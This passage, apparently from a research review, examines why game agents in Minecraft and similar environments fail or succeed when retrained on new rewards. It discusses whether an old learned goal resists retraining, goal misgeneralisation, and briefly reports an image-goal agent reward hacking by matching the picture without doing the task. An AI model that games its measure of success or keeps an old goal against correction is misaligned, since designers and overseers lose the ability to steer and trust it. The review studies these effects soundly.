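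The survival reward is given mostly for exploration. Staying alive for ten minutes earns 2.4, little more than entering one new patch. An agent walking in a straight line enters a new patch about once a second. The original agent could already walk, so it was rewarded often for something it knew how to do, and it learned from the penalties to do this more safely. Besides the reward, the experiment changed the starting times and reset the world after each death, whereas Baker's agents reappeared in the same world and carried on.

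The second experiment aimed to train an agent to craft an iron sword. The agent began as the early-game model, which had imitated human players but had never trained for the diamond pickaxe. The team divided the task into five phases, each rewarding different materials needed for the sword, and started each later phase with the weights from the previous one. Each phase lasted 10,000 ticks, with ten copies of the game running at once. The agent lost 50 points for dying and 0.1 points on every tick.

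The agent made no meaningful progress. The team varied the learning rate, the strength of the KL penalty and another training setting over several orders of magnitude, but the agent always either kept its old behaviour or began to wander at random.

In the third experiment, the agent earned 1 point for common items such as wood, dirt and sand; 5 for coal, iron ore and planks; and 25 for rarer materials. It earned no points for surviving. The team wanted to see whether it would learn to stay alive in order to keep collecting items. Training again started from the diamond-pickaxe agent. The retrained agent collected both common and rare materials well, but it never learned to eat or build shelters and kept dying of hunger or at night.

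The team points out that the original agent had no skills for managing food or building shelters. The discount factor may be another reason. If it was 0.999, as in Baker's training, a reward one minute away counts for 30% of its value and one ten minutes away for about six millionths, so an agent would gain almost nothing at noon from preparing for the night. The agent could also score well without going far. A log is worth 1 point, but the four planks made from it are worth 20, nearly as much as a rare material.

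### Did an old goal resist the sword reward?

The team suggests that the iron-sword agent contained a mesa-optimiser, a learned process inside the network that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. On this view, imitating human players had given the agent goals that overrode the new rewards. The team's other, simpler explanation is that the agent was very unlikely to come across the necessary steps by chance.

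The short training supports the plainer explanation. If each of the ten copies ran for 10,000 ticks, a phase provided 83 minutes of play in total. Baker and colleagues measured 0.19 crafting tables per hour for VPT and 2.5 times as many for the early-game model. Even at the higher rate, the agent would average less than one crafting table per phase, and iron comes many steps later. The diamond-pickaxe training lasted about 14 billion frames, some 28,000 times as long as all five phases together. Redirecting a trained agent can be slow even when the new target is simple. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), an agent in a different game needed most of 600 updates, over a day of training, before it consistently went to the chosen jump pad out of several.

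The effect of the KL penalty can also look like resistance to retraining. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, and the one it used to take 1% of the time now earns a reward of 1. The best compromise between reward and penalty is to take that action 80% of the time with $\rho = 0.2$, but only 2% of the time with $\rho = 2$. The team used much larger rewards than Baker's to overcome the old behaviour, but a larger reward has no effect until the agent earns it. An agent that never earns it will keep its old policy under a strong penalty and may lose its skills under a weak one, and the team saw both outcomes.

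The penalties for time and death may have made matters worse. With a discount factor of 0.999, losing 0.1 on every tick forever gives a return of −100, while dying at once gives −50. So if death ended the episode, an agent that had found no materials would have got a higher return by dying at once than by continuing to search without success.

Other researchers have trained VPT to obtain new items by giving it much more help. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) gave the agent the items it needed at the start, such as a wooden pickaxe for collecting cobblestone, and ended each episode after 1,000 steps. The agent earned a reward of 1 for the target item and smaller rewards when video of its play matched a description of the task better than before. Agents trained in one world could then do the task in others. The starting model also matters. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes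 an agent trained from the original VPT model that did not actually craft the items it needed. Starting from the early-game model avoided this problem.

The following measurements would help to separate the explanations for the iron-sword result:

| Possible cause | What to measure | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hardly ever earned the new reward | The number of rewarded events, with and without the earlier materials supplied | Few events at first, and learning once the agent has the materials |
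| Training was too short | Progress on Baker's original reward, with the same code and number of steps | No progress on that reward either |
| The KL penalty was too strong | The score as the penalty falls, starting from an agent that already earns some reward | The score rises as the penalty falls |
| An old goal competes with the new one | Choices between an old target and a new one, both equally easy to reach | The agent can reach either and often earns the new reward, but keeps choosing the old target |

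The last test needs many episodes, because VPT picks its actions partly at random. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) gave the diamond-pickaxe agent an iron pickaxe and put it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. The reward for mining the diamond was about 20 times the reward for chopping the tree. The agent chose the tree in one episode and the diamond in the next, and those two episodes reveal almost nothing about its preference. In another test, they gave it enough logs for a crafting table, and it dropped them and went looking for trees. They needed over 500 more episodes to see it do this again, and in most of those it used the logs sensibly.

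Without such measurements, the failed curriculum is very weak evidence of an inner goal. An agent with no goals would probably have failed in the same way if it had never earned enough reward to learn from.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

An agent can learn a different goal from the one its designer intended. On the lava causeway, the gold block is always at the east end, so an agent that walks there every time gets a perfect score whether it has learned to reach gold or just to go east. If the experimenter swaps the gold and iron blocks, an agent that has learned to go east will still cross the causeway safely, but it will arrive at the iron block.

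Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They separate an agent's capabilities from its goal, which they say correspond roughly to understanding the dynamics and the reward. A low score alone does not show whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or has become incompetent.

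In CoinRun, a platform game with a new level in every episode, an agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Such an agent's score can also make it look partly successful. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin on the right collected it in 59.13% of levels where the coin's position was random, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The first agent collected so many coins because they often lay in its path. It was not looking for the coin, and it continued to the right after passing it.

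Langosco and colleagues also found that a policy and its value function can learn different wrong goals. The value function gave its highest estimates beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had been in training. When the researchers made this wall passable, the agent walked through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. Someone inferring the agent's goal from its value function would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

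An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned to follow the colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated this test in simpler mazes and plotted preference and capability separately. Separating the two is a good model for reward-change experiments, since an agent's choice between two blocks is weak evidence of preference if it cannot reliably reach both.

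Langosco and colleagues formally distinguish pursuing a competing goal from losing capability. They compare how well an agent's path is explained by pursuit of some goal and by a device following fixed rules. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. For an agent that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point, the probability was 0.07. The calculation is impractical in large environments, but the distinction applies to the iron-sword agents. Those that wandered at random had lost capability, and their behaviour showed no sign of a competing goal.

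A similar mistake can occur in Minecraft. Jucys and colleagues held a villager in brown clothes in place under some leaves, where it resembled a tree trunk. In about 30% of episodes, the diamond-pickaxe agent punched the villager to death, which took around 20 blows. Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, but it could equally be a recognition failure, in which the agent was correctly seeking wood and mistook the villager for it.

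None of these agents had trained on the new situation, whereas the iron-sword agent trained on its new reward and failed to learn. Goal misgeneralisation also does not require a mesa-optimiser, because an agent that has learned a simple rule such as "move right" would behave the same way. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate a mesa-optimiser.

More varied training is the usual remedy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) trained agents with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level, and the agents then found it wherever it was placed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead selects training levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In grid worlds, this method was more robust than choosing levels at random. On the causeway, swapping the blocks in some episodes before changing the reward would show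 the agent that its reward depends on the metal, not the direction.

### Old goals after successful retraining

An agent can learn a new reward perfectly and still keep its old goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find a coloured shape in small mazes. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible targets. The agent earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.1 on each step that did not reach it. Each stage of training lasted three million steps. Of the first 108 agents, 96 went on to a second stage with a new target. Another 190 agents trained with a second object in the maze that had no effect on the reward.

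Brown and Young then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. They used 276 pairs, including colours and shapes that had never been targets, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. The choices were fairly consistent. When they scored every object using three quarters of an agent's results, the scores correctly predicted, for 90% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent chose more often.

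The first target still affected these choices after the second stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. When the two targets shared a feature, that feature became more attractive and the second target's new feature gained less. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

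Brown and Young explain this with a model that they call latent policy gradients. In a simplified version, each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the target's value to a fixed level, $v^*$, by changing only the target's own features:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{v^{*} - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert \phi \rVert^{2}}\,\phi$$

Here $w$ is the list of feature values and $\phi$ marks the target's features with a 1. If $v^*$ is 1 and all values start at 0, training has these effects:

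| Value | Red diamond only | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A red diamond | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| A red cross | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the first stage, the red cross already has half the value it needs. The second stage adds only 0.25 each to red and cross, and the increase for red also raises the value of the red diamond. The retrained agent does as well on the new task as an agent trained only on that task. But when both objects are present and the agent picks one of them, the model predicts that it will pick the old target, the red diamond, about 56% of the time.

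The full model also lets some features count more than others and affect one another. Crosses had the strongest influence on these agents and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too. With 57 settings shared by all 298 agents, the model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of the clearer cases. Accuracy was 77.3% when the model used only the last stage of training, so the earlier stage mattered. Leaving out the order of the stages lowered accuracy only to 87.1%, so the order made little difference overall.

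The model could also predict the effects of retraining when it was set up using only agents that had never been retrained. Its prediction error for agents with two stages of training was 0.185, about half the 0.378 of random guessing. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one algorithm and one type of network, so the strengths of particular colours and shapes may not carry over to other agents.

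These agents usually learned their new target quickly after a brief drop in score. An old goal can therefore persist without preventing an agent from learning a new one, which further weakens the case for an inner goal in the iron-sword experiment. For most of these agents, the old target was also no longer in the maze, so training gave them no reason to abandon it. The lava causeway, by contrast, keeps both blocks, so when the reward moves from gold to iron, an agent that still goes to the gold earns nothing and can learn from the mistake.

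### Editing a Craftax agent

If a network stored its current goal in one place, an experimenter might be able to change the goal without retraining the agent. Another researcher tried this in Craftax, a fast two-dimensional game based on Crafter. The agent was a model-free network with about five million weights, trained for a billion steps on the standard reward.

The researcher first looked for the goal in the network's internal activity, using linear classifiers to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. They were accurate, but so were classifiers given only the agent's observation. An agent with wood beside a crafting table is likely to craft something, whether or not it represents that goal. Changing the activity in the directions the classifiers had found did not make the agent pursue other goals. This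 does not rule out a stored goal, since linear classifiers would miss one with a more complicated form.

The second attempt changed the network's weights. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on 12 new rewards, for behaviors such as killing only cows, making only torches or placing stone on water. The training included a penalty for large changes to the weights. The researcher then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent and measured its average score over 1,000 episodes.

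Copying 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the network) was enough to match the retrained agents. Retraining on the same reward in different random worlds changed many of the same weights, as did retraining on similar tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. When the researcher copied the weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

Retraining on a new reward clearly succeeded in Craftax, where the game itself was unchanged. The agent already did most of the new tasks, so it could earn the new rewards from the start, and it had 50 million steps to learn from them. The iron-sword agent could not earn its new reward from the start and had fewer steps to learn from it.

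Copying the weights still requires retraining, because the researcher had to train an agent on each new reward to find out which weights to copy. The researcher also did not find a general planner that could take any goal. He or she interprets the results to mean that the agent has separate reflexes for different goals, and that the copied weights strengthen some of them. Such an agent can switch quickly between familiar activities, but it would have no reflex to strengthen for a reward that requires something it has never done.

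## Agents that already know Minecraft

Unlike the agents above, some recent agents can pursue a new reward without more training. They receive a goal as a sentence or a picture when the test begins, and they have already learned a lot about Minecraft from text, videos or recordings of other players. They get much further in the game than any agent trained in Malmo. But when such an agent reaches a new goal quickly, that is poor evidence that it learned the rules by playing, because it may have learned them before the test.

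### Four agents and a dragon

Defeating the Ender Dragon is the closest thing Minecraft has to an ending. A player first has to make tools, build a portal to the Nether (a dangerous second dimension), and collect materials there. The player uses these to find an underground stronghold and open its portal to the End, where the dragon lives. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave this goal to four copies of a general-purpose coding agent from Google DeepMind.

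The agents played by writing short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters. A program might make the character walk to some coordinates and mine all the iron ore nearby. The agent then read the results as text, including its position, health, inventory and any errors, and wrote the next program. The four agents shared notes and talked in the game's chat. Their instructions described the objective in one paragraph and contained no strategy.

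They started in a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

| Time since the first program | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 h 42 min | The team lights a portal to the Nether |
| About 5 h 30 min | The team has 15 of the ender pearls it needs |
| 10 h 46 min | One agent calculates where the stronghold is |
| 13 h 17 min | The team opens the portal to the End |
| About 21 h | One agent points out that crystals keep healing the dragon |
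| 27 h 14 min | The dragon dies |

The agents ran 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error. They died 605 times, or once every 2.7 minutes for the team and about once every 11 minutes for each player. The dragon caused only 69 of the deaths. Dying in Minecraft is usually a minor setback, because a player comes back to life and can often recover the dropped items. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve items that open the End portal, and a teammate picked them up two and a half minutes before they would have vanished.

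The set-up made the game easier in several ways. The agents played on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage than on the higher settings and hunger cannot kill a player. Mineflayer gave them the exact positions of nearby blocks, including those hidden behind rock, and a plugin planned their routes. The agents could also read the dragon's internal state. Faldor and colleagues note that playing from images with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. They describe only one run, the first they tried, so the result does not show how often the agents would succeed.

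Two community projects had already reported killing the dragon with more help. One gave 37 high-level Minecraft tools to an agent running Claude Opus 5. The other used Peaceful difficulty and a fixed world chosen for speedruns.

A capable model can also stop making progress. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, OpenAI's model got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour test, but turned to farming after a monster called a Creeper blew it up.

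### What the Gemini agents knew and what they found out

Faldor and colleagues state that Gemini 4 Argon knows a great deal about both Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data. Its search for the stronghold shows how useful such knowledge can be. In Minecraft, a thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold. One agent threw two eyes from different places, recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where the two lines crossed:

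$$p_1 + t_1 u_1 = p_2 + t_2 u_2$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the starting points, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the directions of flight, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the distances to the crossing. The calculated crossing was 43 metres from the portal room, which was well over a kilometre from the team's village. The agent used a rule about the game's dynamics to plan, as a model-based agent would. An agent without that rule would have had to discover what the eyes do before it could plan to throw two of them.

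The agents learned other things during the run. Nineteen minutes in, one of them warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command, and a function that works around it appears in 655 of the team's programs. After an explosion destroyed some dropped items, the agents wrote rules to prevent a repeat. They also found that a stuck dragon would reset if all four of them left the End. They stored these lessons as notes and code, so a later program could use them without retraining.

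It is harder to tell whether the agent learned about the healing crystals by playing or already knew about them. Minecraft guides explain them as a standard part of the dragon fight, so they were probably covered in the model's training data. Yet more than seven hours passed between the opening of the End portal and the message that led the team to destroy them. The agent may have worked out the problem from the dragon's health, or it may have remembered the rule late. An experimenter could ask a fresh copy of the model about every rule in the team's notes. Any rules the copy could not state would more likely have been learned by playing.

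The earlier agent DreamerV3, by contrast, learned Minecraft from its own play. Scientific American reports that it needed about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, with rewards for intermediate steps. The Gemini team had diamonds within two hours. Much of that gap must come from prior knowledge, but the Gemini team also used Mineflayer, which can reveal a diamond inside solid rock, and DreamerV3 had no such help. Because of these differences, the two times can't be used to judge which agent learns faster.

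### Goals given as pictures

Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes Pan, a model with four billion parameters that takes its goal as an image. To ask for a longer wall, the experimenter gives Pan an image of the finished wall. Nobody writes a reward function, and Pan does not train on the specific goals in the test.

Pan learned mostly from internet videos. Alex, a founder of the company, puts the total at about 500,000 hours of Minecraft, seven times the amount used for VPT. The videos don't include rewards or show which keys the players pressed.

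Pantograph supplies the missing goals through hindsight relabelling, in which a later frame of a video becomes the goal for the earlier part. Suppose a player tries to build a tower, falls off and lands beside a pond. The clip is a failed attempt at a tower but a successful example of reaching the pond. From many such examples, a model can learn a value function of roughly this form:

$$V(s,g) \approx P(\text{the player later reaches } g \mid s)$$

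Here $s$ is the current situation and $g$ is the goal frame. The agent can learn this function without any record of the player's actions. Once it has, choosing an action becomes much simpler, because a good action is one that leads to a situation with a higher value. The agent then learns to control the game from a smaller set of recordings that include actions.

This value function is closely related to successor features, with each possible goal frame acting as a feature. Changing the goal means changing $g$, just as changing the reward means changing the weights on successor features. The value function may also share their weakness, because its predictions describe what people in the videos tended to do. A low value can mean that few players tried to reach the goal rather than that it is hard to reach. Pantograph reduces the dependence on any one kind of player by letting the model infer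 a player's habits and skill from the video.

The test goals include walking to a village, adding a wooden floor to a house, extending a stone wall, harvesting and replanting a crop, and getting through a corridor with a Creeper. Pantograph reports that Pan can fight monsters, find particular objects, build structures and cross difficult platforms, including in environments unlike those it had seen. Pantograph made the test environments after training, so they could not have affected what Pan learned. But Alex says the team was looking for interesting things that Pan could do, so the examples probably overstate how well it does on an arbitrary goal.

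Pantograph also reports reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the measure of success without doing what the designer wanted. Picture goals make this possible. If the goal image shows a stone wall filling most of the screen, for example, an agent could match much of the image by standing close to a cliff. A Malmo reward for placing a stone block would rule out that shortcut, though it might allow others.

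A goal picture can be new even when every step towards it is familiar. The videos may never show a player extending this particular wall, but players routinely place stone blocks in a row. Extending the wall therefore shows that Pan can combine or adapt what it has seen, but not that it could learn how an unfamiliar kind of block behaves.

### A world model learned from recordings

Unlike Pan, Dreamer 4 has an explicit reward function, which makes it closer to the original test. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train a world model on video, then use reinforcement learning to train a policy on imagined play inside it. They report that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from offline data alone, meaning it learned from a fixed set of recordings without practising in the real game.

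The world model stays frozen while the policy trains. For a new reward, an experimenter could therefore keep the world model, relabel the recordings with that reward, train a new reward predictor on them, and train the policy again on experience simulated by the world model.

The method would still favour rewards that an agent can earn by playing much as the recorded players did. The model may be inaccurate in places those players avoided, and a KL penalty like VPT's keeps the agent close to a policy that imitates them.

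A separate experiment in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* tested whether the model could predict the effects of actions in dimensions for which it had no action labels. One version of the model was trained on video from all of Minecraft's dimensions, but with action labels only for the Overworld, where the game begins. Its predictions for the Nether and the End scored about 76% as high as those of a model trained with all the labels on one standard measure of image quality, and about 80% as high on another.

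This is direct evidence that knowledge of dynamics can carry over to places that look very different. Moving, digging and placing blocks work in much the same way in all three dimensions, so the model could apply a rule it already knew and did not have to replace one that had become false. Because the model learned the rule from recordings, the experiment does not show how quickly an agent could discover it through its own actions.

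### Tasks without a programmed reward

BASALT dropped programmed rewards because some goals are too hard to specify in code. One of its four tasks is to make a waterfall and take a picture of it. A program can check whether a player has emptied a bucket of water, but it can't easily judge whether the waterfall is good. People therefore compare videos of two players or agents and judge which did better. The organisers' dataset contains over 3,000 of these comparisons and 26 million image-action pairs from nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the tasks.

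A rating system called TrueSkill turns these judgements into scores. Each agent has an estimated skill $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. Leaving out draws, the chance that agent A beats agent B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\beta$ reflects how much an agent's performance varies between attempts. If A's estimated skill is 5 points higher, both uncertainties are 1 and $\beta$ is 4.17, A should win about 80% of comparisons.

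Researchers can use such a rating to compare two waterfalls, but a change of task is harder to study with it. In Malmo, they can calculate the best possible return before and after the change and count the steps until an agent gets close to it. The waterfall task has no such maximum. It also has no reward rule, so an agent cannot apply a new rule to a log of its past steps, as Q-learning can. To plot a learning curve, people would have to compare videos from every stage of training.

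BASALT requires agents to act from images and does not let entrants modify the environment. This makes results easier to compare, but it also means every agent plays under Minecraft's ordinary rules, which people have described and filmed in great detail.

### Why a new goal is weaker evidence than it used to be

The table compares what four agents knew before a test and how they receive a goal.

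| Agent | Main source of knowledge about Minecraft | Form of the goal | What a new goal requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Its own play | Reward function | Training in the game |
| Dreamer 4 | Recorded play | Reward function | Training inside the world model |
| Pan | Internet video | Picture | A new picture |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Its training data | Text | A new instruction |

If DreamerV3 adapted quickly to a new reward, it would have to be reusing knowledge from its earlier play. The Gemini agents could be reusing knowledge from their earlier play or from training data, and a high score does not show which.

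Suppose an agent would reach a new goal 90% of the time whether it learned the rules by playing or knew them beforehand. A success would not change the odds that it learned by playing, because it multiplies them by $0.9/0.9 = 1$. Now suppose the experimenter alters the rules so that an agent relying on its old knowledge succeeds only 2% of the time, while one that learns by playing still succeeds 90% of the time. A success then multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.02 = 45$. If the two explanations were equally likely at first, the probability that the agent learned by playing rises from 50% to about 98%.

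A text goal also gives an agent more information than a reward does. An agent that receives 1 point for an unnamed event learns only that the event is valuable. A language model given the words "Ender Dragon" can draw on everything it has read about the dragon, including where it lives and how to reach it. Telling the model its new goal can therefore also give it a plan, whereas a planner on the lava causeway that is told iron is now rewarded learns only the new reward.

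One remedy is to choose tasks for which remembered facts are less useful. *MineExplorer* (2026) removes basic tasks that depend heavily on Minecraft-specific knowledge and combines the rest into longer ones. In its experiments, strong models could do many of the single-step tasks but did much worse when they had to discover and coordinate hidden prerequisites. These longer tasks separate knowledge of the game from exploration better than the dragon task does, although the models still know how ordinary blocks and tools work.

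SciCrafter tests agents on building circuits from redstone, Minecraft's equivalent of electrical wiring. The agent must light lamps in a given pattern, and the parameters change so that it cannot reuse a memorised design. According to *SciCrafter Says Frontier Models Plateau at 26 Percent*, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-Opus-4.5 each succeeded in about 26% of tasks. Among other weaknesses, they struggled to recognise what they did not know and to find it out by experiment. All three models are older than the one that defeated the dragon, so 26% is not an estimate of what current models can do.

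Other researchers test agents outside Minecraft. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* uses BuilderBench, a block-building test with so many possible behaviours that earlier training could cover only a tiny fraction of them. Agents based on some of the strongest language models available in March 2026 struggled with its hard tasks. But a new structure can still obey familiar physics, so a difficult task may only test whether an agent can find new uses for rules it already knows. Testing whether it can learn a rule requires one it does not know.

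### Changing the rules instead of the goal

Crafting recipes are convenient rules to change because each one is exact and separate from the rest of the game. Players normally make a wooden pickaxe from three planks and two sticks. Researchers have tested language-model agents with altered recipes, so that an agent will fail if it relies on what it has read about the game.

Suppose the agent has six materials, and any one of them could be right for the head and any one for the handle. That gives 36 combinations. The agent knows that the recipe may be unusual but gets no other hints. These are the average numbers of attempts that three kinds of agent would need:

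| Agent | Normal recipe | Altered recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Has never seen a recipe and tries each combination once | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Tries the normal recipe first, then each of the others once | 1 | 19 |
| Keeps repeating the normal recipe | 1 | Never succeeds |

In the ordinary game, the last two agents look identical, and both look far better than the first. Altering the recipe immediately reveals the difference between them, whereas changing the goal from a pickaxe to an axe would not, as long as both had read the recipe for an axe. With the altered recipe, the second agent needs only half an attempt more than the first, so prior knowledge slows an agent very little if the agent can abandon it.

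The experimenter can announce the change or leave the agent to notice it. Researchers have used Polycraft World, a modified version of Minecraft with extra materials and crafting steps, for novelty tests in which the agent gets no warning. The agent first does a task under the usual rules. Something in the world then changes, and the agent has to detect the problem and recover. Detection and recovery need separate scores because an agent may recognise that a recipe has failed and still have no good way to find the new one.

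A third score could measure how much the agent changes its behavior unnecessarily. If only the recipe for sticks is different, an agent that starts testing every recipe has noticed the change but drawn too broad a conclusion. Neural world models had a similar problem in the LoCA experiments.

A good rule change must also make the old plan fail. Altering a recipe does this, but the slippery ground in the LoCA variant did not.

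Once the agent has learned an altered rule, a change of goal becomes informative again. Suppose sticks now come from dirt instead of planks, and the agent discovers this while trying to make a wooden pickaxe, which needs two sticks. Its next goal is a ladder, which needs seven. If the agent goes straight to digging dirt, it is reusing a rule it could have learned only from its own experience. If it tries planks again, it has either forgotten the rule or failed to connect it with the new goal.

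The natural baseline for an agent that stores what it learns in notes is a second copy of the same model without the notes from the first task. Both copies were trained on the same text about Minecraft. If the copy with notes makes the ladder in 10 programs and the other needs 40, earlier experience saved 30 programs. A third copy should have notes of similar length from the ordinary game, to test whether the saving comes from general advice about Mineflayer rather than from the recipe.

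Prior knowledge can still affect such a test. Internet videos show many modified versions of Minecraft, and Alex says that Pan has already seen a lot of them, so a recipe from a popular modification might not be new to it. A model could guess a plausible recipe, such as a pickaxe made from copper, so an arbitrary one, such as sticks from dirt, is safer. The tools also need checking, because if the library that controls the character uses its own stored list of recipes, it may reject the correct combination before the game receives it. The agent would then appear unable to learn a rule it had never been able to try.
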